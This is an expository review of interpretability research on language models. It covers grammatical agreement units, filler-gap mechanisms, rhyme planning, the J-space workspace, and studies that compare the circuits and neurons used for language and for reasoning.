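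When counting objects in Chinese, a speaker puts a classifier before the noun, which depends on properties such as the object's shape. Chinese pronouns can also differ in number and, in writing, gender. Phenomena within each of these kinds of agreement shared 9% to 32% of their coordinates, but phenomena from different kinds shared only 0.5% to 2.5%, which is close to chance. Kryvosheieva and colleagues say the English pattern also holds in Chinese, but these figures support that only within each kind. The model may therefore have no general category for agreement, although Chinese classifiers also work quite differently from English verb endings.

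The same model uses some of the same units for agreement in different languages. The average overlap was 10% between Russian and English agreement phenomena and 2% between Chinese and English ones. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared subject-verb number agreement across 90 languages and found overlaps ranging from 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete descriptions of their syntax, those with more similar syntax tended to share more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs. Related languages also tend to share words and endings, though, so the correlation doesn't show whether the overlap comes from those or from shared grammar.

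There is more direct evidence for English and Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found a single attention head in Gemma 2B that carries the subject's number (singular or plural) in both languages. As Graichen and colleagues describe, shifting the activations for Spanish sentences in a direction taken from English reversed the number of the predicted Spanish verb. Unlike overlap between lists of units, this shows that the model can use the same signal in both languages.

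### Sentences with a missing object

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) ran a similar test on a different part of English grammar. In "I know who the man liked", "who" stands for the person the man liked, so the sentence can end after "liked". Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "liked" a gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it needs another word after "liked", such as "him". Other constructions, including the cleft "It was the boy that the man liked", also have fillers and gaps.

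The researchers wanted to know whether a model represents the gap in the same way in all of them. They took the vector $s$ from a sentence with a filler and the vector $b$ from a matching sentence without one, at the same layer and word position. They then replaced $b$ with

$$b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

where $a$ is a direction of length one. The new vector has the same value as $s$ along $a$ and is otherwise unchanged. They trained $a$ so that, after the change, the model would predict a full stop in place of "him". Since training aims for exactly this effect, success on the same construction proves little. The informative test is whether the direction also works on a construction that was not used to find it.

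In Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, a direction learned from some of seven filler-gap constructions often made the models expect a gap in the others. The effect was significantly weaker on subject-verb agreement and on a control task that had the same final words but no filler. The seven constructions shared only part of the mechanism, since transfer was stronger when the fillers were both people or both things, and weaker for embedded questions and relative clauses. Transfer also did not seem to occur between sentences with one clause and sentences with two.

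In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' comparison, the filler-gap phenomena shared only about 13% of their top coordinates. Both findings can be true, because a direction may be spread over thousands of coordinates, and a list of the top 1% would miss most of it. Both studies also found that filler-gap sentences have little in common with agreement.

### What a syntax module would require

A syntax module would have to handle grammar in general, the model would have to depend on it, and removing it would have to leave other abilities mostly intact.

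Graichen and colleagues found that models that do well on some BLiMP phenomena tend to do well on the others, which they take as a sign of a general syntactic ability. But larger models, and models trained on more text, tend to score higher overall, so many separate mechanisms could improve together and produce the same pattern. Inside models, researchers have found what look more like separate mechanisms for families of related rules, such as those for English agreement or constructions with a gap.

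There is good evidence that models depend on these mechanisms for particular rules, but the evidence for grammar as a whole is mixed. A few neurons and one attention head account for most of Pythia-1B's number agreement, while DeepSeek 7B performed almost as well after researchers disabled the units that responded most to each rule. DeepSeek may have other units that can do the same work, or it may represent grammar along directions that don't line up with individual units.

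Separation from other abilities is the requirement with the least support here. Yao and colleagues measured the effects of their circuit only on agreement, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured damage only on BLiMP, so neither study shows what else the same units do. Finding out would require comparing the effects on grammar with the effects on tasks such as reasoning. The units also overlap with those that respond to changed words, which is a reason to doubt that they handle grammar alone.

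Most of the older research can't fill these gaps. Of the articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 69% tested only English, and BERT and its variants supplied 58% of the results. Unlike a model that writes from left to right, BERT is given the words on both sides of a missing verb. Graichen and colleagues also warn that 81% of the work was purely observational. About 85% of the probing studies reported finding syntax, and that rate varied little between grammatical phenomena, even though models are clearly better at some than at others. Models do worse on many rules that also depend on meaning, such as where "any" or "ever" can appear, and few studies have looked for the mechanisms behind those rules. The review stops at July 2025. The newer experiments intervene on models more often, but they still use mostly English sentences and models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

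## How content is planned and ordered before it is worded

A model can make a verb agree with its subject using only information from words already in the text. A rhyming line is harder because the rhyme comes last and the words before it have to lead up to it. A model that writes one token at a time could wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme, but often no rhyming word would fit. It could also choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

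### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead by giving it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then changed those features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected features for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

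The model changed the rest of the line to suit each new ending, which suggests that it planned ahead. A constant push towards "rabbit" would not explain this change as easily, though it could explain the last word without any planning, since the model would write "rabbit" as soon as the grammar allowed. But this evidence comes from a few worked examples. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which repeated the experiment on small open models, notes that the original study found features for planned words in only about half of its poems. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned in a form that the features did not capture.

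### Whether other models plan their rhymes

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the upcoming rhyme from a model's vectors at different positions. In ordinary text, such predictions get steadily worse for words further ahead. In couplets, probes worked far better at the last word of the first line and at the line break than at positions inside the second line. The signal at the line break appeared only in the larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The last word of the first line determines the rhyming sound, and a probe could pick up that sound even if the model had not used it to choose a word, so these results are not yet evidence of a plan.

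Hanna and Ameisen tested for two kinds of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). In forward planning, a representation of the rhyme causes the model to write that rhyme later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the rhyme. The researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and steered the model towards a different one. This changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so these models plan forward.

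Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but a steered model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. Without steering, models given the changed words still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The plan therefore worked more like the constant push than like a destination for the whole line.

The results for smaller models conflict. *What's the plan?* (2026) reported planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and its abstract describes using steering to change the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* found no such effect in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. In 8,640 generated lines, features injected at the line break almost always determined the next token but had no influence six words later. The paper concludes that these models choose the rhyme when they write it, though it describes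 the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted. The two papers used different steering techniques, so a small model might have a plan that individual features can't change.

### The J-space

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for planned content more generally. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their idea was to find internal directions for things the model could say, whether or not it goes on to say them. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

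$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The fraction measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over positions and 1,000 passages of text, which removes effects that occur only in one passage. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "rabbit" tends, across many contexts, to make the model write "rabbit" now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of such rates of change. To read the lens, they list the tokens whose directions best match the model's current vector.

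There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of only a few directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a typical vector explains less than 10% of its variation. This part shares its coordinates with everything else the model represents, as in the superposition of the toy networks.

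To test whether the contents affect what the model writes, the researchers measure how strongly the vector points along two token directions and swap the two amounts, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. For the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". After they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". Changing the planned word also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning", which leads naturally to "light". That looks like the backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen did not find in Qwen, but it is one couplet, from a different model.

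### Availability for report and for other computations

To test how the model reports what it is thinking of, the researchers told it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer, and when they swapped it for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Some success was to be expected because they had chosen the directions for their effect on output, so they also found the model's vector for each concept by another method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variation. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger outside part.

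The same directions represent intermediate steps that the model never writes. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate step produced the matching answer 70% of the time. These swaps took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and uses it to find the number, and that the swaps don't work simply because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8".

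Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether several computations can use one representation. They replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to fit China. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, including 42 of 48 trials for countries and none for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or it represents them in directions that the lens does not find.

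### What stays outside

Much of what a model needs to write a sentence seems to bypass the J-space. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each with several tasks, and swapped the name of the passage's language at the positions of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

| Task | Before the swap | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
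| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, replacing the features that detect a prompt's language changed the language of the answer. The model may therefore represent the language in at least two ways, one that keeps the output in Spanish and one that lets it answer questions about Spanish. But the swap didn't change the passage, so the model could still have detected Spanish in the text it was continuing.

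Grammar behaves similarly. When the next word of a passage had to be an adjective, the model supplied one, but the lens did not show "adjective" in the J-space. The word appeared there only when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next in the same passage, although the model had used the category both times.

The broadest test removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 still judged whether sentences were grammatical and extracted answers from a text about as well as before. Its scores for summaries, translations and sonnets fell below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet continued ordinary documents fluently, but its text was sometimes generic and missed the specific topic or historical setting.

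Anthropic summarises this by saying that the J-space is not involved in speaking fluently or using correct grammar. That goes slightly further than the test supports, because the researchers deliberately left the directions for the ten most likely next tokens intact, which protected some of the representations the model needs for wording. The results do support the weaker claim that a model can keep its grammar while losing much of the content that would have guided what it says.

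### Objections and replies

In neuroscience, a "global workspace" is a limited store in the brain that makes a few items available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic published invited responses from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, were enthusiastic but pointed out that the J-space has no dedicated population of units, whereas the theory predicts specialised neurons in the brain. They also objected that 25 active items is far more than the three or four usually attributed to human working memory.

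Gurnee and colleagues partly answer the second objection with an additional experiment. When they gave the model lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the lens at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all the animal words appeared, including ones the model had not yet reached. The 25 items are therefore often many words for one idea.

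Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He accepts that models store intermediate steps in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives some access to it. He is less convinced by the finer details, which might have other explanations or might not hold in other models, and he doubts that the model's concepts correspond one to one with tokens. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues consider the case for a global workspace "not conclusive".

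The swaps matter more than the workspace comparison for explaining how a model plans, and Nanda's replication makes the basic result more credible. The standard lens is limited by how well concepts match tokens. It shows a plan to mention blackmail only as "black", because "blackmail" takes more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues built a version for longer words and used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But this version sometimes shows the final answer before the intermediate steps.

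### Keeping track of who has what

The lens shows which concepts are active but not how they are connected. Suppose a story says that Marie has the car keys and Paul has the house keys. A readout of "Marie", "Paul", "car" and "house" would look the same if the owners were reversed, but a model needs to distinguish the two cases before it writes who drives home.

The model does not have to keep every such fact active. When Gurnee and colleagues followed a list of animals with a list of colours, most of the animals disappeared from the lens output after a single colour word. The vectors at the earlier positions still exist, though, so attention heads can copy facts about Marie from where the text introduced them when a later sentence requires them.

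Models may change how they represent a fact when they retrieve it. Gurnee and colleagues describe work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models represent the same facts about a person in different "slots", depending on whether the text is discussing that person now or mentioned them earlier. When asked directly about those facts, the model could use only the slot for the current person. So the order in which a text introduces people could affect which facts the model can most easily use in the next sentence.

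Early evidence suggests that the J-space also helps connect distant parts of a text. Dehaene and Naccache proposed adapting a test from research on people and animals, in which a delay separates two linked events. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the J-space study, suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results that Dehaene and Naccache describe without figures, removing J-space contents impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

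### Writing as working memory

A single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21 first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 at the top only in the last few. A much longer calculation might need more layers than the model has.

Writing out the steps gets around this. If the model writes "21", that token enters the first layer on the next pass, so the model can use every layer for the next step. If a result first appears in layer 70 at one position, attention alone makes it available to later positions only from layer 71 onwards, so the earlier layers can't use it.

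A written token carries much less information than the residual stream vector that produced it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can convey at most about 17 bits, while the vector has thousands of numbers. But writing tokens lets the model continue its computation for as many steps as it has room to write.

If text works as memory in this way, a model that writes out its steps should depend less on its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that removing J-space contents did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. This result comes from one benchmark and one model, and it doesn't show that the written steps accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

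### How plans and written words constrain each other

The layers have a rough order within one pass. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers, and in the last few layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word. So the final layers specialise in wording, but they produce only one token before the whole network runs again with that token added to its input.

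The model therefore continues to plan content while it words a sentence, and the words it has already written limit what can follow. In the French request, a plan to ask for the keys makes a question likely and favours the verb *envoyer* ("send"). Once the model has written "Pourriez-vous", it can still change what it asks for, but switching to *tu* or to a plain statement would produce a bad sentence. If it had started with "Les clés" ("the keys"), it would have had to phrase the request differently, perhaps by asking whether they could arrive by post.

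A plan can also include words to avoid. Gurnee and colleagues used sentences that implied a country or other concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when the task was to name something else, this kind of removal made the model name the implied concept about five times as often. Avoiding a word seems to require an active representation of it.

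The evidence for planning across longer stretches is thin. In seven prompts that told the model to choose an item but not reveal it yet, the lens showed the model's eventual answer while the model was still processing the instruction. This shows that the model selected one word early, but not that it planned an order for several ideas. The rhyme experiments test planning only one line ahead, and rhyme may be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small models for similar groups of features in computer code and cooking and found none distinct enough to locate a plan. Models may also plan in those domains in forms that these methods can't detect.

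## Whether language and reasoning use separate parts of a model

When researchers removed the strongest J-lens directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's output lost much of its content but little of its grammar. Grammar and content are therefore partly separable, although those directions run through coordinates that the rest of the model also uses. Three research groups have looked for separate parts that handle language and reasoning, and they reached different answers, largely because they compared different kinds of parts.

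### Language units in ten models

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran their language localiser on 18 models. In ten of them, from GPT-2 Large to Llama 2 13B, they set the most responsive 0.125% to 1% of residual-stream coordinates to zero. They measured the effect on language with BLiMP and SyntaxGym, which test grammar, and GLUE, which tests broader language understanding, such as judging whether a review is positive.

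Zeroing language units amounting to 0.125% of the coordinates lowered the average score across the ten models from 73.3 to 61.0. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates lowered it only to 73.0. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.8 for language units, which is conventionally a large effect, and 0.1 for random coordinates.

The average hides big differences between models. These are the combined scores for four of them:

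| Model | Coordinates in the top 0.125% | No ablation | Top 0.125% zeroed | Top 1% zeroed | Random 1% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 46 | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 256 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 96 | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 163 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Removing 46 of about 37,000 coordinates from Gemma 2B lowered its BLiMP accuracy from 81% to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy barely changed after the removal of 163 coordinates.

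The units also responded to new material much as the brain's language areas do, most to sentences and least to lists of non-words, with scrambled sentences and grammatical nonsense in between. They responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences. They also predicted activity in people's language areas better than random units did, but only when the researchers used a small number of units. When they used 0.5% of the model's units, random units did about as well.

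The same approach worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same kinds of contrast as Jamaa and colleagues to look for reasoning and social units. Of ten models, only three seemed to have specialised reasoning units and four seemed to have social ones. In Phi-3.5 Mini, zeroing the reasoning units lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 40% to 32%, while zeroing random units did not lower it. In Qwen2.5 3B, zeroing either set lowered accuracy by about nine points.

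Some of these failures are weak evidence about how the models are organised, because researchers can't find the parts that do a task if the model can't do it. Falcon 7B scored 25% on the mathematics test before any damage, which is chance level with four options per question, so it had no mathematical performance to lose. On the false-belief test, which had two options, three of the ten models started within two points of the 50% chance level.

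### Whether the language units are outliers

Hanna and colleagues object that the localiser may have picked outliers, meaning units with unusually large activations. The published version of the localiser study does not address this objection, but some of its results support it and others count against it.

The selected units' weak responses to equations and code count against the idea that they are simply large on every input, because such units would not respond much more to sentences. A unit could still be both large and sensitive to language, though, and one result for Gemma 2B gives some reason to suspect this. Zeroing a random 0.5% of its units lowered its score by 0.8 points, but zeroing a random 1% lowered it by 9.5, averaged over three random draws. One explanation is that at least one of the larger draws included a few units that Gemma depends on heavily. If Gemma has such units,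 the localiser may have picked some of them too.

A good test would be to replace the units' activations with their averages instead of zeros and check whether the model can still do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect the model to fail any task posed in words, because it would no longer understand the question. That is plausible, but destroying outlier activations would also ruin every task. Their experiment is good evidence that language depends on these units, but it provides no evidence that other abilities work without them.

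### Circuits for grammar and for other tasks

Hanna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing circuits, which they tested with activations from real inputs. They chose five formal tasks and five functional ones:

- The formal tasks were matching a verb to its subject, choosing "she" for Maria, knowing where a sentence allows "ever", naming the category that roses belong to, and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult".
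- The functional tasks were working out who received a bottle of water, tracking which object is in which box, remembering the colours of objects, completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year, and naming a country's capital.

Researchers found a circuit for each formal and functional task they tested in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. If these models had a separate language network, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with circuits for functional tasks.

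The circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the circuits for functional tasks. The median overlap, measured as intersection over union, was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 between the two groups. All three medians are well above chance, since two random circuits that each contained 3% of a model's connections would overlap by only about 0.015.

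The tasks whose circuits overlapped a lot were similar in more specific ways. The circuit for naming a country's capital overlapped by 0.43 with the circuit for naming a capital's country. Three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects overlapped by 0.27 on average. When the researchers grouped tasks by their patterns of overlap, three of the grammar tasks formed a cluster, but the next task to join was the one about years.

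Reading English doesn't explain most of the overlap between the functional and formal circuits, even though the functional tasks are also written in English. The study tested two tasks without any language, which were simple sums such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating the last of four random tokens. Their circuits overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, almost as much as the circuits for worded tasks did.

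Much of the overlap between circuits is in their MLPs. Every circuit included all of its model's MLPs, and nearly all the connections shared by every circuit ran from one MLP to another, at all depths. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". Excluding the backbone cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, so pairs of tasks also share connections outside it.

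The backbone does not show that all tasks use the same neurons, because the researchers treated each MLP as a single component. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so grammar and arithmetic could both pass through the same MLP and use different neurons inside it.

### Running one task's circuit on another

The division was clearer in cross-task faithfulness, the share of the model's performance on one task that a circuit for another task recovers. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between a formal task and a functional one, it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping tasks by which circuits could perform them put all five formal tasks together. The division became sharper when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from individual coordinates of the components' outputs.

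These numbers are still low: a circuit that recovers at least 0.85 of performance on its own task recovers about an eighth as much on a typical task of the same kind. The final version of the paper, published in March 2026, says the result suggests that formal tasks share a set of formal mechanisms, even if no task needs all of them. The evidence supports some sharing, but most of what each circuit does seems specific to its task. The median may understate the sharing, because a circuit can fail at another task if it lacks a single essential connection.

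### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han and colleagues objected to the functional category itself. Human brains handle logic, physical intuition and reasoning about other minds in different networks, so there is no reason to expect the circuits for all of these to resemble each other. They divided 46 tasks into four domains based on those brain networks:

- Language had eight tasks, mostly grammatical.
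- Formal reasoning had 20, covering arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- Physical reasoning had nine, such as predicting whether a rubber duck will float.
- Social reasoning had nine, such as saying how someone feels after losing a competition.

The assignment is partly a guess, because neuroscientists have not tested many of these tasks in a brain scanner. The six open models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. They averaged between 81% and 85% accuracy in every domain, so unlike some of the models in the localiser study, they reasoned well enough for a loss of that ability to be detectable.

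The most important 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task overlapped by 12.9% on average within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Disabling them lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The results for each domain were:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
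|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has a large effect on the overall averages because its 20 tasks make up 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations in the ablation experiment. Counting each domain equally lowers the overlap within domains from 12.9% to 11.4% and the accuracy lost from 25.9 points to 19.1, but the separation remains. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

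Language was the most separate domain. Disabling language neurons lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point, and disabling the neurons of other domains lowered language scores by about 0.4 points. The pattern also appeared in each of the six models.

The researchers then sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. These groups matched the researchers' domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. The number of groups was set at four in advance, so the result supports the boundaries between domains but doesn't show that a model has exactly four reasoning or language systems. Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and later layers, though language also had a substantial number in the early ones.

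### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 3% sounds negligible, but it is much more than chance would produce. Han and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is another name for intersection over union. Suppose a model has $N$ MLP neurons and two tasks each select a random fraction $f$ of them. They will share about $f^2N$ neurons, and the two sets together will contain $2fN - f^2N$. The expected overlap is therefore

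$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{f^2N}{2fN - f^2N} = \frac{f}{2-f}$$

With $f = 0.001$, the overlap expected by chance is 0.05%. The observed overlap between domains is about 60 times as high. Even language, the most separate domain, shares about 20 times as many neurons with the others as expected by chance.

The smallest of the six models makes this more concrete. It has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, so each task selects 1,311. If two tasks share $s$ of their $k$ selected neurons, then $J = s/(2k - s)$, which gives

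$$s = \frac{2kJ}{1+J}$$

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Shared neurons out of 1,311 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selections | 0.05% | about 1 |
| Language and another domain | 1.0% | about 26 |
| Different domains, on average | 3.0% | about 76 |
| Two language tasks | 9.9% | about 236 |
| Same domain, on average | 12.9% | about 300 |

These figures apply the averages across all six models to one model's size, so they are only illustrative.

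Random selection from the whole model may underestimate the overlap expected by chance. Many neurons may have no influence on any answer at the last position, and tasks that all drew from a smaller pool would share more neurons by chance. But the pool would have to be as small as 1.7% of the model for chance alone to produce an overlap of 3%. Some of the neurons shared between domains probably have a general function, such as helping the model choose between two candidate answers.

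The last row of the table shows that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their most important neurons. For language tasks, the figure is 18%. The "language neurons" in this study are therefore partly overlapping sets, and no single set handles every language task.

### What disabling the neurons can show

Han and colleagues disabled neurons by patching, which tests only what differs between two versions of a problem. "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" have the same form, so accuracy could stay high after patching even if the model needed its language neurons to read the problem.

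Checks on Qwen2.5 32B largely deal with this problem, because replacing activations with averages or zeros removes information whether or not it differs between the two versions. Disabling language neurons still hurt language about 10 times as much as other domains with averages, and 12 times as much with zeros. The main method, swapping values, gave a ratio of 49, so it exaggerates the separation, though the separation is real.

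The size of the damaged set also matters. These are the results for the same model, using swapped values:

| Share of MLP neurons disabled | Accuracy lost within the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Disabling 5% of the neurons does serious harm everywhere, so the less important neurons that several domains share matter a great deal together.

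### Whether wording and format explain the groups

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, such as words for objects and materials in physical problems, or for people and feelings in social ones. Neurons that respond to topics could therefore produce the same groups without doing any reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways.

The researchers first ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters. It got 77% of the language problems right but no more than 9% in any reasoning domain. A problem counted as right only if the model answered both versions correctly, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 scored below that on reasoning because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains, but this fell to 1.6 times when the researchers left out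 language, and the remaining effect was very weak. GPT-2 therefore separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the kinds of reasoning.

The comparison with GPT-2 rules out the possibility that the problems alone produce the four groups in any model. It is weaker evidence that the groups come from reasoning ability, because GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size, age and training. The method selects neurons that respond to the difference between two versions of a problem, so in a model that hardly reacts to that difference, it would select mostly noise. A better comparison would use copies of one large model from different points in its training, before and after it learned each kind of task.

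For the other test, the researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of their wording. Grouping by shared words recovered the four domains with a score of only 0.12, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neurons. Using a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences raised the score to 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still had greater neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for sentence meaning, but the effect was only about a third as large as when they controlled for shared words. Similar meaning seems to explain some but not all of the grouping by neurons.

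Format may also have influenced the results. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case and the word "Answer". Three of the social tasks used a similar template. Arithmetic tasks end in numbers, so neurons that raise the scores of numbers would help with most of them. The researchers scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, where neurons that help choose the answer's form are likely to be prominent. The comparison of wording may capture some of these similarities, but it doesn't cover the answers.

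The language domain is also less varied than its name implies. Five of its eight tasks test singular and plural, and three of those match a noun to "this" or "these". Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that tests of this kind of agreement share far more units with one another than tests of most grammatical phenomena do. A broader sample of grammar might have made language look less unified.

### Why the studies reach different answers

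The three studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result:

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Up to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 8 billion | 24 to 123 billion |
| Parts compared | Residual-stream coordinates | Connections between components | MLP neurons |
| Reason for choosing a part | It responds more to sentences than to non-words | It affects the choice between two answers | It affects the choice between two answers |
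| Amount kept | 0.125% to 1% | Enough to recover 85% of performance | 0.1% |
| Non-language tasks | Mathematics and false beliefs | Mostly tracking objects and recalling facts | Formal, physical and social reasoning |

The most direct disagreement is over how much reasoning ability a model loses when its language units are disabled. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect it to lose everything, while Han and colleagues measured a loss of less than a point. But the two groups' "language units" do different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues find theirs by contrasting sentences with non-words, which picks out any unit that helps the model process coherent text, and nearly every task needs those units. Han and colleagues contrast phrases such as "the key is" and "the keys are", so they find neurons that help to choose a grammatical form, which the model doesn't need to do a sum. Both claims could be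 true, because a model might depend on a broad system for reading text in everything it does and also have more specialised neurons for choosing grammatical forms.

The studies disagree about circuits less than they seem to. Hanna and colleagues found a 15% overlap between formal tasks, higher than the 10% Han and colleagues found between language tasks. The studies differ mainly in how much language overlaps with everything else, which was 11% in the circuits and 1% among the neurons.

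The threshold probably explains much of that gap. A circuit has to recover 85% of performance, so it includes many connections that each contribute a little, whereas the strictest neuron sets leave out such minor contributors. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons, overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap across them. The ratio for circuits, 0.15 to 0.11, is also about 1.4. Connections and neurons are different things, so the close match may be a coincidence, but it makes sense if specialisation is concentrated in the most important parts. Specialisation should then fade when a study counts minor parts equally and reappear when a measure takes importance into account. Cross-task faithfulness does take importance into account, and on that measure the circuits for language and reasoning differed.

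The kind of unit also affects the result. A connection between two whole MLPs can't show whether two tasks use different neurons inside them. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with smaller units, but these were coordinates of the components' outputs, and the axes for those coordinates are largely arbitrary. The resulting circuits were about as large as those made of whole components, and nearly all tasks had low overlap with each other. Arora and colleagues' comparison suggests that MLP neurons would have given much smaller circuits, and perhaps clearer groups.

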